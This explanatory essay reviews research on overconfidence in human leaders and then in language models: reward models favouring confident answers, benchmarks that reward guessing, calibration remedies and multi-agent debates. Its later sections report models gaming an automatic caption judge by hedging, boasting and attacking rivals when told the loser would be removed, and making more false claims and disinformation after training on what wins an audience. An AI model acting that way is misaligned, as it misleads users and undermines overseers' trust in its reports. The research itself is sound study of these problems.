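Promotion records show whom boards chose, but rarely who wanted the job. To study who seeks leadership, Mayoral and colleagues asked 155 American online workers to answer 24 general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were of each answer. The researchers then invited them to apply to lead a team in a later study. Leaders would earn double pay, but applying took about half an hour, only 5% of applicants would succeed, and the rest would get nothing for their time. The 55 people who applied had an average overconfidence score of 13.1, compared with 4.0 for those who declined.

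People who overrate themselves might simply have expected to be in the top 5%, so the next study, with 156 people, dropped the selection procedure and extra pay. It asked participants how strongly they would prefer leading a team to being an ordinary member. Overconfidence still correlated at 0.30 with wanting to lead. Overconfident people also tended to think the role matched their abilities, and the researchers suggest that they seek high positions to confirm their opinion of themselves. A more ordinary explanation is that people like jobs they expect to do well. Seeing the role as a good match correlated at 0.82 with wanting it, so the two questions may have measured nearly the same thing.

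Differences in who applies can have a large effect on who is chosen. Suppose half of a company's staff are overconfident, and 40% of them apply for a post, compared with 20% of the others. A panel that chose an applicant at random would pick an overconfident person two times in three.

The company may also get worse managers. McCormick (2024), in *How C-suite leaders can choose better managers and avoid this major pitfall*, reports on a study in which managers who had volunteered performed worse than people who had been told to take the role, and attributes the difference to overconfidence. Asking suitable people to apply, or considering everyone at a certain level, would remove some of the advantage overconfident people get from volunteering, without anyone having to detect overconfidence.

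### Dominance in the workplace

Mayoral and colleagues also expected overconfident people to seek rank through dominance, because prestige depends on skills that others can check. In their third study, 165 people imagined looking for a leadership job. The more overconfident ones slightly preferred a company in which a few people at the top held most of the power. Participants then imagined dividing a $4,000 bonus within a team of four that they had led. On average they kept $1,365, more than an equal share of $1,000. Someone one standard deviation more overconfident than average kept about $230 more. This is indirect evidence about dominance, because the money was imaginary and keeping a large share of it is selfish but involves no intimidation.

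For the last study, students in Spain and the Netherlands recruited 205 pairs of supervisors and subordinates from various organisations. The subordinates took a short test of overconfidence and answered questions about themselves, such as whether they would use aggressive tactics to get their way. Their supervisors answered the same questions about them and also rated each subordinate's social standing in the country on a ten-rung ladder, first at the time of the study and then as they expected it to be in five to ten years.

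Overconfident subordinates described themselves as slightly more dominant (a standardised effect of 0.13) but no more prestigious. Supervisors did not generally see them as more dominant, and did not expect them to rise further than others. The researchers did find an indirect effect: overconfident people said they were more dominant, and supervisors expected people who said this to rise a little further. This effect is tiny, about a fiftieth of a rung for a subordinate who is 20 points more overconfident.

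In the MBA teams, people who over-claimed still had higher status after seven weeks, but supervisors in real jobs expected no such advantage. However, the study recorded supervisors' expectations about income, education and employment over many years, which may be a poor guide to who gets the next promotion. A separate, unplanned analysis found that supervisors expected dominant subordinates to advance only when they also respected those subordinates' skills. If that holds up, aggression helps people at work mainly when colleagues already think they are skilled.

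### Recruiters and interviewers

In a field study reported in *Playing the trump card* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2019), human-resources consultants assessed candidates for a real leadership position and were more likely to recommend the overconfident ones. The consultants may have noticed abilities that the overconfidence test missed. In another of the paper's five studies, the researchers reduced this doubt by setting the candidates' competence themselves. More confident candidates seemed to have more leadership potential at every level of competence.

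Overconfidence may also improve how candidates perform in interviews. Ronay and colleagues found that overconfident participants suffered less from stress and made better pitches when giving a five-minute job talk to an expert panel. A panel that preferred them was therefore judging the pitches correctly, even if it drew the wrong conclusions about the people who gave them.

There is some evidence that the same calm doesn't make people better at the job. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe an experiment in which Tenney, Logg and Moore told some people they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done badly. The two groups then scored about the same on an equivalent test. Similar experiments with trivia, athletic tasks, endurance and attention gave the same result. Observers who bet money on the maths test still backed the confident group,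 even though they knew the researchers had made people confident at random. Jobs that consist largely of speaking to audiences may be an exception, because the interview resembles the work.

Interviews that favour confident people may also favour people from higher social classes. Belmi and colleagues proposed that overconfidence helps to preserve the class hierarchy, and tested the idea with a mock job interview. Students took a trivia quiz, guessed how they ranked, and later answered an interviewer's questions on video. Students from higher social classes were more overconfident about their rank, and strangers who watched the videos thought overconfident students were more competent. The researchers did not assign anyone's confidence or class, so these findings are correlations. Students from wealthier families may also have had more practice at interviews, or an accent that viewers associated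 with ability, which would have helped them make a better impression regardless of how they thought they ranked.

### When office makes people overconfident

Senior people could be overconfident because of how others treat them. Mayoral and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Fast and colleagues in which prompting people to feel powerful made them more confident of their own competence. They also cite Fiske and colleagues, who found correlations of up to 0.88 between people's social status and how competent others think they are. A new manager whose staff begin to treat her as an expert because of her job could easily conclude that she is one.

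Regular feedback does not necessarily correct such beliefs. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers whose company repeatedly ranked them against one another and paid them according to the results. The managers still predicted better results than they got. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those with the most flattering memories tended to be the most overconfident. The Chicago MBA students had also inflated their old test scores, but this company had the true rankings on file and could check them before promoting anyone.

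The study did not follow people before and after they became managers, so it does not show that the job distorted managers' memories. Banerjee and colleagues measured confidence before promotion, but their candidates were already senior executives. Earlier success may have both inflated their confidence and made them good candidates.

Murphy, Barlow and von Hippel (2017) followed school pupils over several years to test whether overconfidence came before popularity. Pupils who overrated their sporting ability later became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. This order makes it less likely that pupils overrated their sporting ability simply because they were already popular.

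The contrast between sport and intelligence is harder to explain. If overconfidence helps most where ability is hard to check, pupils should have gained more from overconfidence about their intelligence than about sport, where everyone can see who wins. Perhaps sport matters more to popularity at school, so a false reputation for it helps more. Overconfident pupils may also have joined more teams and made friends there. And popularity is only loosely related to the respect and influence that adults compete for at work.

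### Voters

Voters rarely get four hours with a candidate, as an interviewer might. Moore and Bazerman argue that voters tend to favour confident candidates, and cite Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman's analysis of speeches by candidates for the US presidency. The more optimistic candidate won nine of ten elections. If optimism were unrelated to winning, the more optimistic candidate would win nine or more of ten elections only about 1% of the time.

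But candidates who are ahead have more to be optimistic about. An incumbent with a strong economy will probably sound hopeful and win, and might have won even with gloomier speeches. Moore and Bazerman raise this objection themselves. The speeches also expressed hope about the future, and a candidate can be hopeful about the country without overrating her own abilities. VU Amsterdam's *Overconfidence an electoral advantage for presidential candidates* applies Ronay and colleagues' research to elections, but experiments on job applicants are indirect evidence about voters, many of whom choose mainly by party.

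Politicians can also sound confident without feeling it. In January 2020 Donald Trump, then president, said his administration had the coronavirus "totally under control". That March, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play down the danger. His public assurances were a bluff to the extent that they went beyond what he believed. Voters seldom learn what politicians privately believe, so we can learn very little from elections about whether sincere overconfidence does better than pretence.

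Voters don't always reward reassurance either. Moore and Bazerman contrast Trump with Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister of New Zealand, who warned early that the virus was serious and imposed a strict lockdown. She won re-election in October 2020, and Trump lost the following month. Two elections in very different countries prove little, but Ardern's win shows that a leader can acknowledge a serious threat and still be re-elected.

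Politicians can easily avoid the punishment that boasters suffered in the experiments by saying nothing that can turn out to be false. Moore and Bazerman note that in the 2020 campaign, it was safer for Joe Biden to promise to "build back better" than to promise a particular rate of economic growth. They also warn of a confidence arms race, like the one among advisers who competed for customers. Once every candidate sounds completely certain, voters can't use confidence to judge who would govern well.

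### Pundits

Political forecasters make a better test than politicians because researchers can ask them for predictions and compare those predictions with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about two decades with 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

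Journalists and audiences may prefer a guest who says a government will fall by Christmas to one who lists reasons it might not. Experts with strong opinions may also be keener to appear on television. Fame could itself make experts more confident, since those who are regularly asked for bold predictions may come to believe they are good at making them. Tetlock's comparison between famous and obscure experts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

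In 2013, Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten came closer to measuring how audiences respond to confidence, using sports predictions on Twitter. Pundits gained more followers by sounding confident than by being right. Followers could have checked the predictions against the scores within days, but following a pundit is free, and a bold one may be more fun to read. The finding is therefore better evidence of how people gain attention than of whom an audience would trust with its money.

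## Whether people's choices favour overconfident AI systems

People now ask large language models, such as ChatGPT, many of their questions. People judge the models or their answers at three points. Raters compare answers, and developers use the ratings to train models. Researchers rank models by test scores, which influence what developers build and release. Users decide which answers to rely on. A preference for certainty at any of these points could give developers a reason to produce overconfident models, even if nobody wants them.

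### Sounding sure and having wrong estimates

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Each date looked like a confident answer, but the changing dates suggest that the model's internal estimates were far from certain. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then usually picks one of the likelier words. Giving all 365 dates the same probability would be reasonable for a birthday that was not in its training data, but the model would still output a date, which would almost always be wrong.

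*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: its internal probabilities, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another, and users normally see only its text, not its internal probabilities.

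After pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training can make their internal probabilities too high. It can also leave a model with useful internal estimates that never reach the user. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models without special training tend to state the same few confidence levels, which separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' word probabilities do. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than internal probabilities for models trained to follow instructions.

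### How ratings become training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, explain the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores are meant to predict the raters' choices:

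chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp[score of B − score of A])

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point more. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

A reward model can learn to favour any feature of the answers that raters tend to choose, including style. If raters pick the hedged version of an otherwise identical answer 45% of the time, the reward model should score it 0.2 points lower. This preference is mild, but a language model can gain those 0.2 points every time it drops a hedge, so it may learn to rarely hedge unless something else in the training prevents it.

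Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for overconfidence in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the winning answers and 5.02% of the losing ones, so an answer containing one won about 47% of the time. Expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in losing answers (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%). Plain statements, which contain neither kind of expression, did best. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which fits these figures only if "confident" includes plain statements.

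Raters may also have marked hedged answers down because they were more often wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. Answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those that expressed certainty. If the rated answers followed the same pattern, some of the apparent dislike of hedging was a preference for correct answers.

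The reward model's preference looked much stronger than the raters'. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. By the formula above, the 2.68-point gap between certain and uncertain openings implies that raters would choose the certain one about 94% of the time. The exact figure means little, because it is odd to score unfinished answers.

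Leng and colleagues ran a better test because they kept the answers identical. They added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher. That is reasonable for a good answer, but the same thing happened with answers that had originally lost their comparisons. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before.

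Both teams also compared models before and after this kind of training. Leng and colleagues found that models stated a wide range of confidence levels before training and mostly very high ones after it. Zhou and colleagues found that the earlier versions in the GPT-3 family expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version trained on preferences expressed certainty more often.

### Newer measurements and other causes

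In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. They had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how often that answer won. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no connection between the trait and winning.

| Trait of an answer in Chatbot Arena | Connection with winning |
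|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| Longer | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |

If the AI judge could pick a more confident answer in every pair, a value of 0.10 would mean that this answer won 55% of the votes. If it could do so in only half the pairs, the more confident answer would have won 60% of the votes in those pairs. Voters therefore mildly favoured confidence, about as much as they favoured accuracy. The figures are correlations, and confident answers may also have been longer, better organised or more often right.

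Overconfidence also has causes other than ratings. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) studied an earlier stage of training, in which models learn from examples of instructions and good responses rather than from people's choices between answers. Models became more confident in languages with little training data, even when those languages were absent from the examples and performance did not improve. The paper recommends label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct word slightly below 100% to reduce the push towards complete certainty.

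*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews another explanation, "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability on one favoured answer at the expense of others that might be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. These findings suggest that raters' taste for certainty is not the only problem, so developers need to look at other stages of training as well as changing the ratings.

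Training can even reward too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains models to caption images, using an automatic judge that models could exploit by hedging systematically. A caption that says "a dog or a cat" is presumably harder to mark wrong than one that says "a dog". The system therefore reduces the reward once a caption contains more vague phrases than its length allows:

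adjusted reward = reward × exp(−c × number of excess vague phrases)

If c were 0.1, five excess phrases would cut the reward by about 39%. The direction in which training pushes a model therefore depends on how the judge scores vague answers.

### Training models to express the right amount of confidence

Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. The first retrains the reward model so that high stated confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring, then adjusts the reward:

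reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

When the model's stated confidence is 90%, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. Both remedies improved calibration, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With the first remedy, one model's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

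The second formula rewards extreme claims. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment is 0.04 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.2 if it states 100%. A proper scoring rule, like the one used to pay the tournament debaters, avoids this problem by giving the highest expected reward for an honest estimate. *Position* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can further worsen calibration, and describes using proper scoring rules as a training target. The model predicts its chance of answering a question correctly, and the rule compares that prediction with its success rate over repeated attempts.

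Training of this kind can work. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had mostly been confident when wrong learned to state much lower confidence in its wrong answers, without reasoning less accurately. Signals inside the model suggested that it already contained information about which answers were doubtful before the training. Training mainly made its stated confidence reflect that information better, so at least some of the original overconfidence came from failing to express the uncertainty already represented in the model.

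Developers can also change what raters look for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a rating guide that ranks confident, entirely wrong answers lowest, with "I don't know" above them. Answers that are correct and confident, or that express uncertainty precisely, rank highest. A guide like this could stop a reward model from learning that hedging is always bad, if raters can tell which answers are wrong.

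A well-calibrated model can still give many wrong answers. If it states 20% confidence in answers that have a 20% chance of being right, its calibration is perfect, but users may prefer the response "I don't know". Whether a model learns to respond that way depends partly on how researchers score it.

### Tests that pay for guesses

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so she should always guess. If each wrong answer costs three points, the same guess is worth:

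0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

If a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L).

| Expected score from answering | Error costs 0 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of being right | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% chance | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% chance | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
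| 95% chance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only if chance is above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers, but most tests for language models do not. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

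Test scoring gives developers a reason to build models that guess when they should abstain, but it is a weaker explanation of why models sound sure. On a multiple-choice test, a model that picks B and adds that it is only 20% sure scores the same as one that picks B without comment. Raters' dislike of hedges, however, gives developers a reason to build models that leave out the warning.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

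| Results on SimpleQA, per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Declined to answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if each error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 right and o4-mini 20.2. GPT-5-mini's errors also rose to 76.7. A comparison of its two sets of results shows that only about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave under the ordinary instructions. So the questions it had declined to answer were mostly ones it was likely to get wrong.

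The comparison also shows that developers do not always follow accuracy scores. OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini scored lower on this test. The researchers argue from incentives that test scoring keeps hallucinations common, but they did not measure how much any developer's decisions depended on scores.

### What happens when errors cost points

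Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalised. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score when told errors cost 1 | Same, with check |
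|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy score but raised its score when the grading deducted a point for each error, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check.

When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or made reasonable estimates and failed to act on them. The check's success suggests that failure to act was at least part of the problem, because the models could have treated disagreement between two answers as a warning.

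*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models largely ignored penalties for wrong answers when these were described in their instructions. It then trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction for a wrong answer. Models trained with different deductions learned different levels of caution on logic puzzles, maths and medical questions. So far, a separate model trained for each penalty has done better than one model that adjusts to whichever penalty applies.

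Some published results now count errors separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, though accuracy remains its main measure. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in the reports that accompanied nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most existing tests already supply the measure of confidence and the record of right and wrong answers needed to calculate one.

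There is little evidence yet that the newer measures have stopped developers from releasing models that guess. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate must refer to the questions it did not answer correctly. This would mean that the model answered almost 40% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 5%, a split that the accuracy figure alone would not show.

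### Users deciding what to rely on

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell when a model is right. Their experiments used answers from three models and involved 301 Americans. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Most knew little about the topics, so they had to judge mainly by what the model wrote.

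The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, but the ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% or 60% of the time. Most of the useful information the models contained about their own reliability did not reach the reader.

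On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which left two of the models right only 55% and 50% of the time. Someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The selection of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

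In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted explanations most when they included "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. A developer could therefore make people trust a model more by lengthening its explanations.

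The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two already matched. People became better calibrated and better at recognising errors, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A warning that an answer may be wrong is of limited use to people who have no better answer and cannot look one up. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

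In a game about obscure capital cities, Zhou and colleagues let players either rely on an AI system called Marvin or look up the answer later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies. They relied on it almost 90% of the time when those words expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when they expressed doubt. They also relied on it almost 90% of the time when the words were a plain statement, expressing neither certainty nor doubt. Without special instructions, the nine models tested expressed any certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers, so users would have taken nearly all of the rest as confident.

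Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. For one group, Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy. For the other two, he was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds, either certain when wrong or doubtful when right, and reliable afterwards.

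| Share of good decisions | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin too sure at first | 76% | 86% |
| Marvin too doubtful at first | 66% | 98% |

The group with a reliable Marvin made good decisions 97% of the time overall and had learned to read its wording almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. People who started with an overly doubtful Marvin recovered fully once it became reliable, but those who started with an overconfident one recovered only partly. This last group relied on Marvin's doubtful answers only 9% of the time, so most of their later mistakes probably came from looking up answers when Marvin's confidence was now justified. They seem to have punished Marvin for its earlier errors, as people punished overconfident witnesses, and lost points because they kept doing so after it improved.

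The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Players also got immediate feedback on every decision, which someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a court case may never get. Neither team let people choose between a confident model and a cautious one, so the experiments are better evidence about people's trust than about which model they would pick.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that models express doubt without being asked and state answers plainly only when they are confident. Users in the game would have benefited from such a model, but it might lose votes on a site like Chatbot Arena, where people tend to vote against answers that admit uncertainty.

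## Whether competition between AI agents or their developers favours overconfidence

Competition makes AI systems steadily more overconfident only if systems differ in how overconfident they are, users choose the more overconfident ones more often, and developers copy that overconfidence into later systems. Developers can do this by training a new model on an older one's answers, reusing the training methods that produced a successful model, or imitating a rival.

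A mild preference for overconfident models has a large effect if developers repeatedly copy the models they prefer. Suppose calibrated and overconfident models start out equally common, and in each generation developers make 55 copies of each overconfident model for every 45 copies of each calibrated one. After ten generations, about 88% of models are overconfident. The preference has no lasting effect if developers correct the overconfidence in each generation.

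No experiment has yet tested all of this together for overconfidence. Several have tested parts of it, often for a related trait such as boasting, deception or risk-taking.

### Models that both expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether models overrate their chances against a rival. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. One side has to lose, so accurate bets would average 50.

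The researchers also made models debate copies of themselves, so being better than the opponent could not explain a model's confidence.

| Average stated chance of winning | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, bets visible to the opponent | 63.5% | 74.2% |

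Confidence rose in every version, even though each model had read its opponent's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished about 75% confident or more. The average bet was almost the same whether or not the opponent could see it, so there is little sign that models were bluffing to intimidate each other.

The models also differed in how much they bet, so selection could favour some over others. When models faced copies of themselves, their average opening bets ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a small DeepSeek model. Each average is based on only 12 bets, so the ranking is rough.

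Prasad and Nguyen's experiment cannot show whether overconfident debaters win, because its AI judges disagreed with each other and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. They mention Johnson and Fowler's theory that overconfidence helps competitors, but a debate is a poor test of it. In that theory, overconfident players gain by claiming prizes that others leave alone, whereas the AI debaters had to compete whatever they thought of their chances.

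A simple instruction also reduced some of the overconfidence. When the prompt asked models to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by only about 3 points during the debate. A company that uses a model can therefore make it less overconfident without waiting for a new one.

### Boasting under threat of removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined how models behave when losing has a stated penalty. They gave four leading models of the time the same task over several rounds and showed each model the others' proposals. In the competitive version, they told each model in its prompt that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

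Another AI model then scored the proposals for four behaviours: puffery (exaggerated claims about one's own work that nobody can verify), inflammatory language, attacks on rivals and flattery. The researchers combined these into an "over-competition" score. Puffery was the most common under pressure.

| Over-competition score, four models | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal and a fair judge |
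|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions with a known answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat had a much larger effect on the two tasks without a correct answer. It also lowered accuracy on the search questions from 24% to 20% and the factuality score for the essays from 0.50 to 0.26.

The fair judge was another AI model that commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and originality after every round. It reduced the boasting and partly restored the essays' factuality, to 0.36, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models settle on similar answers and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

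Puffery is closer to bluffing than to overconfidence, because the researchers scored what the models wrote, not the models' estimates of their own accuracy. The same models took part with and without the threat, so the experiment shows that a prompt can make existing models boast, not that boastful models replace modest ones.

In one version, the models voted on which proposal was worst, which gives a hint about which models survive. The results roughly matched the models' ranking on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models judged one another mainly on quality. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive model and also ranked highest, so a preference for boastful proposals could explain part of the result. GPT-5, the next best model, was among the more restrained, so a model could do well without boasting much.

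### Whether confident agents sway other agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent can build on another's answer. Overconfident agents could gain influence in these groups even if no human prefers them.

The most direct evidence comes from Agarwal and Khanna (2025), who found, according to Prasad and Nguyen, that long, highly confident arguments could persuade models to accept falsehoods. That result alone does not show how much the confidence mattered, because the arguments were also long. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites newer work showing that agents with high-status personas persuade other agents more, and that peers that seem capable can make an agent abandon correct reasoning. A persona is a description in the prompt, so it can give an agent high status without making it more able. But these findings could reflect deference to a title rather than to confidence.

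Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how models respond to advice attributed to another model. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then told the adviser's answer and how accurate the adviser usually was. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy.

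Models stuck to their first answers when they could see them. They changed their minds 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed the earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Yet they also gave opposing advice more weight than it deserved. The correct response depends on the model's first confidence, p, and the adviser's accuracy, a:

chance that the first answer is right = p × (1 − a) / [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a]

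If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model should still be about 56% sure and keep its answer. If the adviser's accuracy were 95%, the model's confidence should fall to about 14%. An agent that could state its own accuracy unchecked would therefore gain a lot of influence by exaggerating it, even over a listener that reasoned perfectly. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers supplied the accuracy figure and the adviser expressed no confidence of its own.

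Other work suggests that influence often depends on how many agents give the same answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model faced seven peers, some of which gave a wrong answer while the rest, its allies, did not. The smallest models went along with the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies, 25.2% with two, and 3.5% with four, when the wrong answer was a minority view. Large models conformed only 7.1% of the time even with no allies. If agents follow the majority, one very confident agent has limited power, though it could still matter by persuading a few others early on.

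*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) likewise found that a persuader's messages only partly explain how beliefs change. The structure of the network, the other agents and the presence of competing persuaders also mattered. Many agents changed their beliefs without showing it in their messages, so those messages would not fully show who had influenced whom.

None of these experiments let agents bid for work, which would be a closer test of selection. Cognition Labs' coding agent Devin 2.1, released in 2025, gives a score for how likely it is to complete a task. If customers hired whichever agent gave the highest score, an overconfident agent could beat a more capable, well-calibrated one, much as the more confident human advisers found more buyers.

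### Training models on what wins an audience

The study that comes closest to testing selection is about deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

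This procedure does copy a winning trait into a successor. The next table compares models trained by the second method with their untrained versions. "False claims" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two. GPT-4o judged both.

| Model and task | Trained model's win rate | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
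| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
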